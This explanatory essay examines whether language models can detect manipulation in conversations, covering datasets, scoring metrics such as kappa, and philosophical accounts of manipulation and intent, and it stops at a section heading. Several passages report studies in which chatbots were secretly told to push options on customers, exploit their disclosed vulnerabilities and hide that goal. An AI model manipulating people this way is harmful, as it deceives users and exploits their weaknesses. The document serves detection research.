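# Whether language models can assess manipulation and persuasion by a speaker

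## What a model is asked when it assesses a speaker

Manipulation detection is the task of deciding whether one person in a recorded conversation was manipulating another. Manipulation is roughly any influence other than coercion or rational persuasion (giving someone reasons and evidence to weigh). It seems to work by interfering with a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. In the past few years, researchers have begun to try large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on this task, using film dialogue, customer-service chats and court transcripts. In Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, Yuxin Wang, a computer scientist who built a dataset for manipulation detection, describes one hoped-for use, a tool that would warn people when someone is trying to manipulate them.

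In an invented hearing before a judge without a jury, a tenant is suing her landlord for the return of a deposit, and the landlord's lawyer is questioning her. "You had a newborn that winter and you hardly slept," he says. "So you can't really be sure what state those walls were in, can you?" The tenant replies that her baby was in hospital the week his client sent the bill. The judge cuts in. "Answer the question, please. I have eleven more cases this morning." After a pause, the tenant says she supposes she can't be sure.

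A model may first be asked whether anyone in the exchange is manipulating anyone. The lawyer used a mother's exhaustion to make her doubt her own memory, which sounds bad, but testing a witness's memory is a large part of what cross-examination is for. The model may also be asked who is manipulating. Besides the lawyer, the candidates include the tenant, who did not answer the question and may have mentioned the hospital to win sympathy, and the judge, who put pressure on a nervous witness. A third question is which technique the speaker used, such as evasion or sowing doubt. A fourth is the speaker's intent, meaning what the speaker was trying to bring about in the listener and by what means. The lawyer may have wanted to find out how much the tenant really remembers, or to make her give up a memory he knew to be true, and he could have used the same words for either purpose. A fifth is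 the effect on the target, the person whose belief or choice the speaker is trying to change. That effect is hard to assess here because the lawyer addressed the tenant but his target was the judge, who has said nothing about the walls.

### Why one answer does not settle the rest

In *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) asked models three separate questions about courtroom conversations: whether the dialogue is manipulative, who the primary manipulator is, and which techniques that person uses. A model can answer the first correctly and still get the other two wrong. In the paper's opening example, where two parents argue over a $2,000 birthday party, ChatGPT-4o correctly identified the dialogue as manipulative but named the wrong speaker and the wrong technique.

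The question "who is manipulating?" can have more than one answer. In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people labelled 4,000 film dialogues and reported some in which the two characters were manipulating each other. The labellers also answered a separate question about whether the manipulation had a victim. Spotting a technique does not establish manipulation, because lists of techniques are broad. The eleven in *CLAIM* include persuasion, which, as defined there, can work through reasoning.

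Intent is harder to identify than technique, and the best evidence comes from a study in which the researchers planted the intent. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shop and service chatbots that a business has secretly told to push a particular option. The researchers first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended when not told to push either, then instructed it to push the other one on a customer who had mentioned, for example, being short of money. One task for their detectors was to distinguish ordinary sales talk from pushes that exploited what the customer had disclosed. Another was to distinguish pushes that came from the business's instruction from those the model made unprompted.

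Detectors could still do the first task when the instruction also told the chatbot to hide its goal. They scored 89% to 90% on AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing earns 50%. On the second task they fell to 61% for some models and 53% for others. Two people who tried 50 of these hidden-goal replies got 56% and 66% right. The goal does leave some trace in the words, since adding hidden-goal examples to the training mix raised the 53% to 84%. But that training requires cases in which someone knows what the speaker was after, and nobody has those for the landlord's lawyer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tries to show chatbot users the tactics being used on them, faces the same difficulty. It makes the persuading model commit to a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply, because a reliable classifier without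 that inside access "remains an open problem".

Detecting a manipulative technique is also different from measuring its effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed an everyday question with a chatbot that had a hidden agenda in most conditions, and rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then had GPT-4o grade the conversations using detection prompts from earlier work. Its yes-or-no answers were almost uncorrelated with how far people's beliefs had moved (0.04 for the *CLAIM* prompt and −0.02 for the *MentalManip* one). As Shen and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the prompts fail to detect manipulation, because a manipulative message can fail to change someone's belief.

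A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind had a similar result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's propensity (how often it uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt) from its efficacy (how much it changes what people believe or do). Across 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Efficacy is not evidence of manipulation by itself either, since good evidence also changes people's minds.

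### Why a courtroom

Courtrooms make a useful test because speakers' goals are easier to identify there than in most conversations, where an outsider has to guess them. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2025) uses cross-examinations from three American trials because the speakers' roles show whether their goals are opposed, a trial ends with a winner and a loser, and the lawyers are trained in strategic questioning. The speakers are also competing to influence the decision of a third party, the judge or jury.

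The US Federal Rules of Evidence limit cross-examination to the witness's credibility and what the witness covered when questioned by their own side, and they allow leading questions to a hostile witness. So a lawyer may ask a question of the form "you can't really be sure, can you?", though it may still be manipulative.

Some of this tidiness is assumed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that American prosecutors have a duty to seek justice, not just convictions, and that an expert witness may have no personal stake in who wins. Intent and effect also can't be observed directly in a courtroom. A verdict shows which side won, but not which remark persuaded the judge or jury.

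### How a model comes to do the task

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a sequence. According to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), developers first train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, then on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and then adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements. This process is not designed to produce a manipulation detector, so anyone who wants a model to detect manipulation has to instruct it or train it further.

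Research papers call a language model that labels or scores text an "LLM-as-a-judge", or just a "judge". Because the transcripts include real judges, "judge" here always means the court official, and "model grader" means the language model.

The simplest set-up is zero-shot, in which the model receives only instructions and a transcript. Wang and colleagues told the model to determine whether the dialogue contains "elements of mental manipulation" and to answer only yes or no. Their prompt does not define manipulation, so the model relies on whatever notion of it was learned in training.

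Few-shot prompting adds solved examples to the prompt. When Wang and colleagues supplied three, two of them manipulative, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 66% to 72%.

The first stage of *CLAIM* uses chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model thinks step by step about what the plaintiff's and defendant's statements suggest, reasons about their goals, and sums up each party's intent in a sentence. Those summaries then go, with the transcript, to the models that give the verdict. One limitation is that the prompt mentions only the plaintiff and the defendant, so in the deposit hearing it does not call for a summary of the judge's intent, or of the lawyer's aims as distinct from his client's.

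Fine-tuning continues the model's training on cases that people have already labelled, and it can help a lot. In the chatbot study by Jiang and colleagues, small fine-tuned detectors that saw only the reply told exploitative pushes from ordinary ones 79% of the time. Zero-shot graders averaged 62% at best, on a test where guessing gets 50%. These graders were small or cheap models, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest ones. What a model learns from fine-tuning is partly specific to the cases it was trained on. Detectors trained on three kinds of customer vulnerability and tested on a fourth scored 73% AUROC, against 84% for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering all four. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on existing datasets about related subjects, such as stress and hate speech, detection did not notably improve.

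### Scoring the answers

Researchers score a grader by comparing its answers with labels that people gave to the same dialogues. Accuracy is the share of all answers that match. Precision is the share of the grader's yes answers that people also labelled manipulative. Recall is the share of dialogues people labelled manipulative for which the grader also answered yes. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The base rate is the share of all dialogues in the set that people labelled manipulative.

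Kappa measures agreement after taking out what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the grader labels a share *g* of the dialogues "yes" and people label a share *h* "yes", they would agree by chance on a share *gh* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *h*) of the dialogues.

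Suppose that 62 of 100 dialogues are manipulative, and that a model answers yes to every one without reading it. Its accuracy is 62%. It misses no manipulative dialogues, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.62, so its F1 is 1.24 / 1.62, or about 0.77, which would look respectable in a results table. Its kappa is zero, because observed agreement is 0.62 and chance agreement is also 0.62 (1 × 0.62 + 0 × 0.38).

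Real models have come close to this. On a test set of 583 film dialogues, 399 of them manipulative, Wang and colleagues ran two models zero-shot, and the counts they publish yield these scores:

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

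Llama-2-13B said no to nine dialogues out of 583. It still beats GPT-4 Turbo on accuracy and on F1, and GPT-4 Turbo, which was plainly telling some dialogues apart, has a lower accuracy than a rubber stamp. Both models are long out of date, but the arithmetic is not. (Some papers report a "macro" F1, which averages the score for manipulative dialogues with the score for the others. The always-yes model in the 62% example would get only 0.38 on that version, so it matters which one a paper means.)

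Agreement scores for newer models still need correcting for chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model graders, ten of them from the spring 2026 frontier group, on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Raw agreement with people exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader, and a grader with 85% agreement had a kappa of roughly 0.48. The gap also appears in medicine. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

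Precision can also mislead, because it changes with the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that caught 76% of rule-breaking replies and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless ones. Only 8.3% of the replies broke the rules, so just 32% of those it flagged were real violations. With a base rate of 62%, the same grader would have a precision of about 89%. This matters for manipulation because a dataset's makers often determine its base rate. Manipulative talk is fairly sparse in film scripts, so Wang and colleagues filtered them for likely cases, and about 70% of the dialogues in the resulting set are manipulative. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to how many false alarms the grader would raise in ordinary conversation.

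Kappa can also fall towards zero when one label is rare, even for a grader that handles the rare cases well. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of manipulative dialogues caught and the share of the others cleared. A model that always answers yes scores 0.5. In the film test Llama-2-13B scores 0.52 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.64, the same order as under kappa. Collot and colleagues add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answers are known, but for manipulation they rarely are. Outside experiments that assign the speaker's goal, the only reference answers are the judgments of people who read the dialogue, so a grader's score measures how far it agrees with those particular readers and with whatever they took manipulation to be.

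## What manipulation is and whether it requires intent

People who label a dialogue as manipulative are applying some idea of what manipulation is, but they rarely have to define it. Philosophers have been trying to define it since the 1970s and still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives a good overview of the disagreement. It begins with an invented example in which Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and he has tried giving her reasons without success. It then lists ten tactics, short of force, that he might try next.

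Three of the ten are useful for testing definitions because they work so differently. In a guilt trip, Irving makes Tonya feel guilty for preferring her own plan. In nagging, he keeps pressing her until she gives in. In exaggeration, he overstates the merits of his plan and the drawbacks of hers. Most people would call all three manipulation, at least in typical cases, so a definition that leaves one out needs a justification.

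### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Irving's first attempt was rational persuasion. At the other extreme, coercion leaves the target no reasonable choice. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, count an incentive as coercive when it is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. By that test, threatening to burn down Tonya's house would be coercion, but threatening to sulk would not. Coercion still depends on the target thinking clearly because, as Klenk points out in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply.

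Deception means getting someone to believe something false. It overlaps with manipulation, and exaggeration is often both. But a child who nags for an ice cream can be manipulative without deceiving anybody, so manipulation isn't just a kind of deception.

Philosophers have reached no consensus on which nudges are manipulative. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, deliberate changes in how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better without forcing them. For example, a surgeon who favours an operation might tell the patient that 90% of people survive it, rather than that 10% die, which is equally true but less encouraging. Some defenders of nudging argue that this can't be manipulation, because the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid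 bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. The same reply applies to a lawyer, who has to word a question somehow but still chooses the wording.

Whether an act is manipulation is also a separate question from whether it is wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving is the FBI interrogator trying to find it, he may be entirely justified in guilt-tripping her, but he is still manipulating her. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat Allen Wood's example of a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having security remove him. People might well applaud the politician for this. A model grader's label of "manipulative" is therefore not in itself a criticism, though most readers will take it as one.

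### Testing the main accounts

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. On a strict reading, this means influence that works without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of Irving's tactics fits this reading, because Tonya deliberates throughout, though under the influence of guilt, weariness or bad information. On a loose reading, it means any influence that isn't itself a reason. This covers the guilt trip and the nagging, but also dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking. A philosopher could exclude the smoking warnings by counting fitting emotions as part of reason, but would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

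Sound arguments are also a problem for this account. Jongepier and Klenk describe Moti Gorin's case of a politician who cares nothing for the environment, discovers that voters care about it, and wins office by giving them sound arguments for protecting it. Gorin and several others think she manipulates the voters even though they reason well. Not everyone will share that intuition, because it isn't obvious what the voters have to complain about if the arguments are sound.

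Some newer versions drop the idea of bypassing. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning and interferes with it, so that the target fails to respond properly to her reasons. Exaggeration fits this account well. But Tonya's self-interest, her moral duties and what makes sense given her present beliefs can give her conflicting reasons, and the account needs to specify which ones count.

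A second account treats secrecy as essential. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "hidden influence", a covert subversion of someone's power to decide. In later work they add that the target is unaware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Exaggeration counts as manipulation under this definition because it usually works only if Tonya doesn't notice it. Another of Irving's tactics, making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, also counts.

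Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for defining manipulation as hidden influence, because they can work even when the target sees them. In Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a father who wants his daughter Janice to cancel a holiday in Brazil spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice may know exactly what he is doing, feel guilty anyway, and cancel. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reports that Susser and colleagues classify such open influence as coercion or as persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons. This position is consistent, but it implies that a nagging child is either coercing or arguing badly. People also complain about manipulative advertisements they have seen through, and Jongepier and Klenk observe that this complaint would be a conceptual mistake if manipulation were hidden by definition.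 A dataset that used this definition would have to label obvious guilt trips as not manipulative.

Robert Noggle proposed the trickery account in 1996, and Klenk calls it the most influential account of manipulation. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. Irving is trying to create a false belief when he exaggerates, and to make Tonya feel more guilt than she should when he sends her on a guilt trip.

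The account also explains why making someone feel guilty is not always manipulative. Barnhill pairs the Brazil story with another in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father again spends the weekend telling her that what she did was wrong and that she should give the money back. She feels very guilty and returns it. He has not manipulated her, because this time her guilt fits what she did. A reader who didn't know whether Janice had taken the money could not tell whether her father was manipulating her.

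Barnhill still thinks the trickery account is too broad. An adviser manipulates a president by flattering his image of himself as tough to talk him into a harsh policy, but not by truthfully telling him that the policy will win him re-election, even if the president ought to have been thinking about something nobler. Barnhill therefore amends the account to require that the target fall short in ways that typically go against the target's own interests, or are likely to in the circumstances.

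Nagging is a different kind of counterexample to the trickery account, because a parent who finally buys the ice cream need not believe anything false or feel anything unsuitable. Michael Cholbi's work on willpower suggests repairing the account by saying that nagging wears down the target's resistance until she forms an intention that doesn't reflect her real values. Klenk gives another counterexample, in which a school cafeteria manager places the healthy food where pupils will tend to take it. The manager wants them to eat better but does not intend them to have a faulty state of mind.

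The natural account of nagging is that it works by pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this account, with the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. The account also fits guilt trips, since Irving pressures Tonya by making her feel guilty about her choice, but it doesn't fit exaggeration at all. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

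That claim is still too broad. The judge in the deposit hearing pressured the tenant by hurrying her, but few people would call that manipulation. Joel Rudinow proposed a suitable restriction in 1978, which is that pressure is manipulative only when the speaker aims it at a weakness he thinks will stop the target from resisting. The lawyer meets that condition if he chose to bring up the newborn because he thought exhaustion and shame would make the tenant fold.

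Rudinow's full definition counts either deception or playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation, so it can accommodate all three of Irving's tactics. But it doesn't explain why people use one word for both trickery and pressure if they are different things. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation mixes coercion with deception, but plain nagging involves no deception.

Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) offers a single account of pressure and trickery, on which manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery fits because adopting a false belief or an unsuitable emotion is a mistake. Manipulative pressure fits because it only works if the target acts against her better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. This is neater than Rudinow's definition, but it is less clear whether it describes nagging correctly. A tired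 parent who buys the ice cream against her better judgement has made a mistake, but identical nagging might instead lead a parent to decide calmly that an hour's peace is worth the money, which is not a mistake.

Some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is associated with a loose set of features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen developed a similar view in a 2025 book. For Cohen, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. Exploiting a psychological vulnerability, a lack of transparency and a departure from what people would expect in the situation all count towards that resemblance. If Cohen is right, manipulation has no sharp boundary, so asking graders for a score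 would suit it better than asking them a yes-or-no question.

The argument continues. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with comments from four other philosophers to follow in March 2027. In the meantime, anyone building a grader could follow Barnhill's later advice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, to focus less on the definition than on which feature of an influence prompted the charge of manipulation and whether that kind of influence is a problem.

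### Whether a manipulator has to mean it

Jongepier and Klenk separate two requirements that philosophers tend to conflate. The general requirement is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions. The specific requirement is that the manipulator must have an intention with a particular content. Common usage supports the general requirement. Marcia Baron imagines someone apologising for having manipulated a friend and adding that they didn't mean to and hadn't realised they were doing it, which would be a strange apology.

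On Noggle's 1996 account, speakers manipulate only if they are trying to produce a belief, desire or emotion that they themselves regard as faulty. Sincere speakers therefore don't manipulate, even when they are wrong. If Irving tries to make Tonya feel guilty and honestly thinks she ought to, he isn't manipulating her. Nor is a salesman manipulating his customers if he believes his own inflated pitch. According to Werner, Noggle accepted that people who sulk to get attention are not acting manipulatively if they really believe they are entitled to it.

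Radim Belohrad instead locates the dishonesty in the gap between the intentions a manipulator shows and the ones he has. The influence itself may be in plain view. The account fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while working to destroy him. It also fits exaggeration presented as neutral advice and the shop chatbots that hid a business's instructions from the customer. It is harder to apply in a courtroom, because everyone knows which side the landlord's lawyer is on. To count as manipulative, he would need a further concealed aim, such as wanting only to rattle the tenant while pretending to test her memory.

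Nagging is again the obvious counterexample, since a teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone has no hidden purpose. On Gregory Whitfield's weaker version, the manipulator's intentions need only be deniable. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, replies that this leaves open how plausible the denial must be, and to whom. The reply seems right. Much of what people object to in nagging and guilt trips is unrelated to whether anyone is fooled about the purpose.

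Other philosophers require less. Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it, and that they may be unaware of having this intention. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and in Manne's telling this seems to be their purpose, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it.

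Klenk builds on this observation to define manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether the chosen method helps the target see what reasons she has. An honest persuader would have chosen a different method if the first had not revealed reasons to the target, but a manipulator would not have switched for that reason. The politician with the sound environmental arguments counts as a manipulator because she would have used anything that won votes. The nagging child and the cafeteria manager also count as manipulators. Exaggeration is manipulative too when the speaker is indifferent to whether the claims are true, and Klenk compares manipulation to "bullshitting" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk that shows no regard for truth. None of these people has to intend to give the target a faulty belief or feeling.

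Klenk gives the example of a marketer whose poster sets out the real benefits of a medicine. The marketer can pass the test without caring about the welfare of everyone who walks past, so long as the poster is meant to work by showing them reasons. A persuader can also reveal reasons without offering arguments, because a picture or a show of feeling can help someone see what matters.

Klenk adds a second condition, that to avoid manipulating, a speaker must also choose a method that *would* reveal reasons to the target. Taken literally, this counts a sincere expert as a manipulator if their explanation is too muddled to help anyone. Klenk can't have intended that, since the account is based on lack of care. The first condition is a better guide to what Klenk means.

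On Klenk's account, whether the lawyer in the deposit hearing was manipulating the tenant depends on whether he would still have brought up her sleepless winter if he had thought that tiredness had no bearing on her memory. If he would have used it anyway because it upset her, he was manipulating her, even if he never planned to make her doubt something true. For Klenk, this doesn't settle whether he acted wrongly, which depends on the norms of the setting, and a courtroom has unusual ones.

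Requirements weaker than intent also matter for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imagined platform whose software tries out messages and layouts and keeps whatever makes people buy or vote as its owner wants. The software may settle on something that would plainly be manipulation if a person had chosen it. If manipulation requires intent, then none occurred, or it occurred only in a looser sense. On Klenk's account, this can be manipulation in the full sense, to the extent that nothing in the system's operation reflects concern for how the influence works. Another option is to ask whether the designers took enough care to prevent it.

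### Putting the standard in the speaker's head

Werner argues against "influencer-centred" accounts, which define manipulation by the speaker's own beliefs about what is good for the target. Noggle's 1996 account is the model for these. In one of Werner's cases, a racist school principal speaks to a student from an oppressed group with elaborate condescension, meaning to make her afraid. Noggle's account implies that he is not manipulating her, because he sincerely believes that fear is the right thing for her to feel.

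Werner then goes further and invents Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state for everyone else is whatever serves Egon. Egon flatters, lies and plays on people's emotions, but he believes he never leads anybody astray, so on this account he never manipulates anyone. The more self-serving a speaker's view of other people, the harder it becomes to call him manipulative, when one would expect the reverse.

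The standard can also count innocent behavior as manipulative. Suppose that the principal, out of professional habit, is for once helpful and respectful to the student, while still believing that she would be better off uneducated. His decency would then be manipulative, because it moves her away from what he considers her ideal condition. Werner regards cases like this as the best evidence against the account. They may not be, because a defender could answer that a man acting out of habit isn't attempting to lead anyone astray, though this answer doesn't apply to Egon, who knows what he is doing.

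For anyone assessing a transcript, the most important objection is the practical one that if the standard is in the speaker's head, other people can hardly ever tell whether the speaker met it. Noggle conceded this difficulty and hoped that people would examine their own intentions. Werner doubts that even this would work, because an honest person would have to decide whether to go by her own ideals or her listener's, and the account doesn't settle which.

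The alternatives also have problems. If the target's ideals are the standard, speakers often can't know whether they are manipulating, and someone who exploits a person's irrational sense of guilt may not count as a manipulator. An objective standard would let outsiders check, but reasonable people disagree about how much anger or shame a situation deserves. Werner finds mixed accounts such as Barnhill's more promising, though they are harder to state and defend. In 2018 Noggle suggested using the speaker's own standards when blaming individuals and objective standards when making public policy. Screening thousands of conversations looks more like making policy, while telling a tenant that a particular lawyer manipulated her looks like blaming an individual.

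Klenk's account handles Egon's case better, since Egon plainly doesn't care whether his methods reveal reasons. But it still depends on why the speaker chose his method. Klenk argues that this should be easier to investigate than an intention to mislead, because one can ask whether the speaker passed over an available method that would have revealed reasons. Researchers can rerun a chatbot with different instructions, which they can't do with a person such as the landlord's lawyer.

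When someone speaks on another person's behalf, it can also be unclear whose beliefs matter. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on a campaign advertisement, and asks whose opinion of its arguments decides whether it is manipulative. A lawyer's question raises the same problem, because the lawyer may believe that the tenant's memory is poor while the landlord, who supplied the detail about the baby, knows that the memory is accurate.

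### The sceptical argument

All this can make the whole task look hopeless. The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a speaker manipulated someone depends on what the speaker intended.
2. A transcript records what people said and does not contain their intentions.
3. Nobody can identify something from a record that leaves out what it depends on.
4. So no reader of a transcript, human or model, can identify manipulation.

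The third step, which people who make the argument usually leave unstated, is the weakest. It would also mean that readers can't detect lies from a transcript, since a lie depends on what the speaker believed, and beliefs aren't in transcripts either. Yet a reader can catch a witness in a lie when the same transcript contains an earlier admission. Threats and jokes also depend on intent, and readers recognise them all the time.

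People infer a speaker's intent from the words and their context, including the speaker's incentives and consistency. Keith Dowding, as Noggle reports, holds that persuasion is free of manipulation if speakers offer only reasons they themselves accept, express only feelings they have, and want to reach the truth or a real agreement. A reader can partly check these conditions by looking for inconsistencies. If the landlord was also up every night that winter but his lawyer treats his memory as perfect, the lawyer probably doesn't accept the argument that tiredness makes memory unreliable.

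That inference is weaker in court, however, because arguing one side is a lawyer's job. Failing Dowding's conditions also does not prove manipulation, because they are sufficient but not necessary for its absence.

The second premise is too strong if it means that words carry no trace of intent, since even the shop chatbots' hidden goals left some trace in their replies.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the account of manipulation. One can describe pressure and hidden influence without saying what the speaker wanted the target to believe, and Hanna's version of the trickery account uses objective standards to judge the target's state of mind. Baron and Klenk still set a condition on the speaker's state of mind, but a much weaker one. Rejecting the premise doesn't always make the reader's job easier, though. A reader who adopts the hidden-influence account has to work out what the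 tenant noticed instead of whether the lawyer meant to mislead.

The remaining objection is that an assessor need not be certain. A verdict can be a probability, and the standard rule for updating one shows what a transcript can contribute:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of these words if the speaker is manipulating / chance of these words if not)

Suppose one speaker in five in some setting is manipulating, so the odds of manipulation start at 1 to 4. A remark that manipulators are three times as likely as other speakers to make raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A second, independent clue that is four times as likely to come from a manipulator raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. Together the two clues justify a fairly confident suspicion, though neither is proof by itself.

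The same rule supports part of the sceptic's argument. If an honest cross-examiner and a manipulative one would ask about the tenant's sleep in the same words, the ratio is 1 and the question doesn't change the odds. Any confidence the reader then has comes from the starting odds or from elsewhere in the hearing. Estimating the ratios also requires evidence, and without cases in which the speakers' aims are known, a model's "75%" may be only a guess.

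### What an assessor would have to know

The accounts send an assessor looking for different things, and a transcript supplies some of them better than others.

| Account | What the assessor must know | In the deposit hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | The target's mind: how the influence worked | Whether the tenant reconsidered her memory or simply gave way |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | The target's mind: what she noticed or could easily have noticed | Whether she saw what the question was meant to do |
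| Trickery, by the speaker's standards (Noggle, 1996) | The speaker's mind: what he thinks true and fitting | Whether the lawyer believes her memory is sound |
| Trickery, by objective standards (Hanna) | The facts | Whether her memory of the walls is accurate, and how far tiredness affected it |
| Pressure on a weakness (Rudinow) | The speaker's mind: what weakness he thought she had | Whether he expected exhaustion or shame to make her fold |
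| Hidden intentions (Belohrad) | The speaker's mind: his real aim and the one he shows | Whether he was testing her memory or only appearing to |
| Negligence (Klenk) | The speaker's mind: why he chose this method | Whether he would have asked even if tiredness were irrelevant |
| Resemblance to clear cases (Cohen) | Some of all these, and the norms of the setting | How far the question departs from ordinary cross-examination |

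Facts are often the easiest of these to obtain, but they usually come from outside the conversation. Dated photographs of the walls would show whether the tenant's memory was accurate, but a grader that receives only the dialogue can't see them. Similarly, a reader can't tell whether Irving overstated the merits of his plan without knowing how good the plan is.

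## Whether models can infer intent from a conversation

Much of the research on this question began with MentalManip, a 2024 dataset of 4,000 film dialogues. The speakers are fictional, so nobody can ask them what they meant. Wang and colleagues renamed the two characters in each dialogue "Person1" and "Person2", and defined mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's state of mind for the manipulator's benefit. This definition could include an honest advertisement, but it excludes a nudge meant purely for the target's own good.

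Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, with three students per dialogue, and agreed only moderately. They first decided whether a dialogue contained manipulation. If it did, they chose up to three of 11 techniques, including denial, evasion, playing the victim, intimidation, accusation, and persuasion or seduction. If the manipulation had a victim, they also chose up to two of five vulnerabilities: naivety, dependency, low self-esteem, an excessive sense of responsibility, and over-intellectualizing. They didn't have to write down what the manipulator was trying to achieve, so the labels don't record intent.

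Models of the time often misclassified general nastiness as manipulation. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to flag dialogues that merely contained profanity or other abuse. They then tested three models on 899 dialogues that all three labellers had marked as non-manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them, Llama-2-13B flagged 879 and Llama-2-7B flagged 895. Some confusion is understandable, since intimidation, shaming and displays of anger are on the list of manipulation techniques but also occur in ordinary arguments. People who swear at each other may not be trying to get anything, though. Emotional tone wouldn't have helped the models much, because the manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues had a similar mix of emotions, with joy and anger the most common in both.

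GPT-4 Turbo was worse at naming techniques. When it detected "persuasion or seduction", the labellers agreed 78% of the time, but when it detected "playing the victim role", they agreed only 6% of the time. Part of that gap is due to how often each technique occurs. Persuasion or seduction makes up about a quarter of the technique labels in the set and playing the victim about 3%, so a model that overuses both labels will be wrong far more often when it applies the rarer one.

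### How the mix of cases changes precision

The base rate has the same effect on the yes-or-no question. To find likely examples for MentalManip, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo over the whole film corpus. They then read 1,378 of the dialogues it had flagged and judged 464 to be manipulative, a precision of 34%.

The final test set contains only dialogues that all three labellers agreed on, and about 69% of them are manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo's precision on that set was 79%, but this doesn't reflect an improvement in the model.

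In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the newer GPT-4o on the same set and got a zero-shot precision of 74%. A program that always answered yes would have scored 69%, and GPT-4 Turbo had already done better, so the improvement is less impressive than a comparison with the 34% suggests.

GPT-4o's precision depends heavily on the share of dialogues that are manipulative. It caught 95% of the manipulative dialogues in MentalManip, and its other scores imply that it also flagged about 74% of the rest. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a dialogue was manipulative by only about 1.3, which is weak evidence. Because 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, the odds started at 2.24 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.3 gives the precision of 74%. If one conversation in 20 were manipulative, the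 odds would start at 1 to 19 and the precision would fall to about 6%. The real figure would probably be higher, though still unlikely to reach 74% outside a set like this one, because MentalManip's non-manipulative dialogues were selected by a search for manipulative ones and were harder to tell apart from manipulation than everyday talk is.

### Asking for the speakers' intentions first

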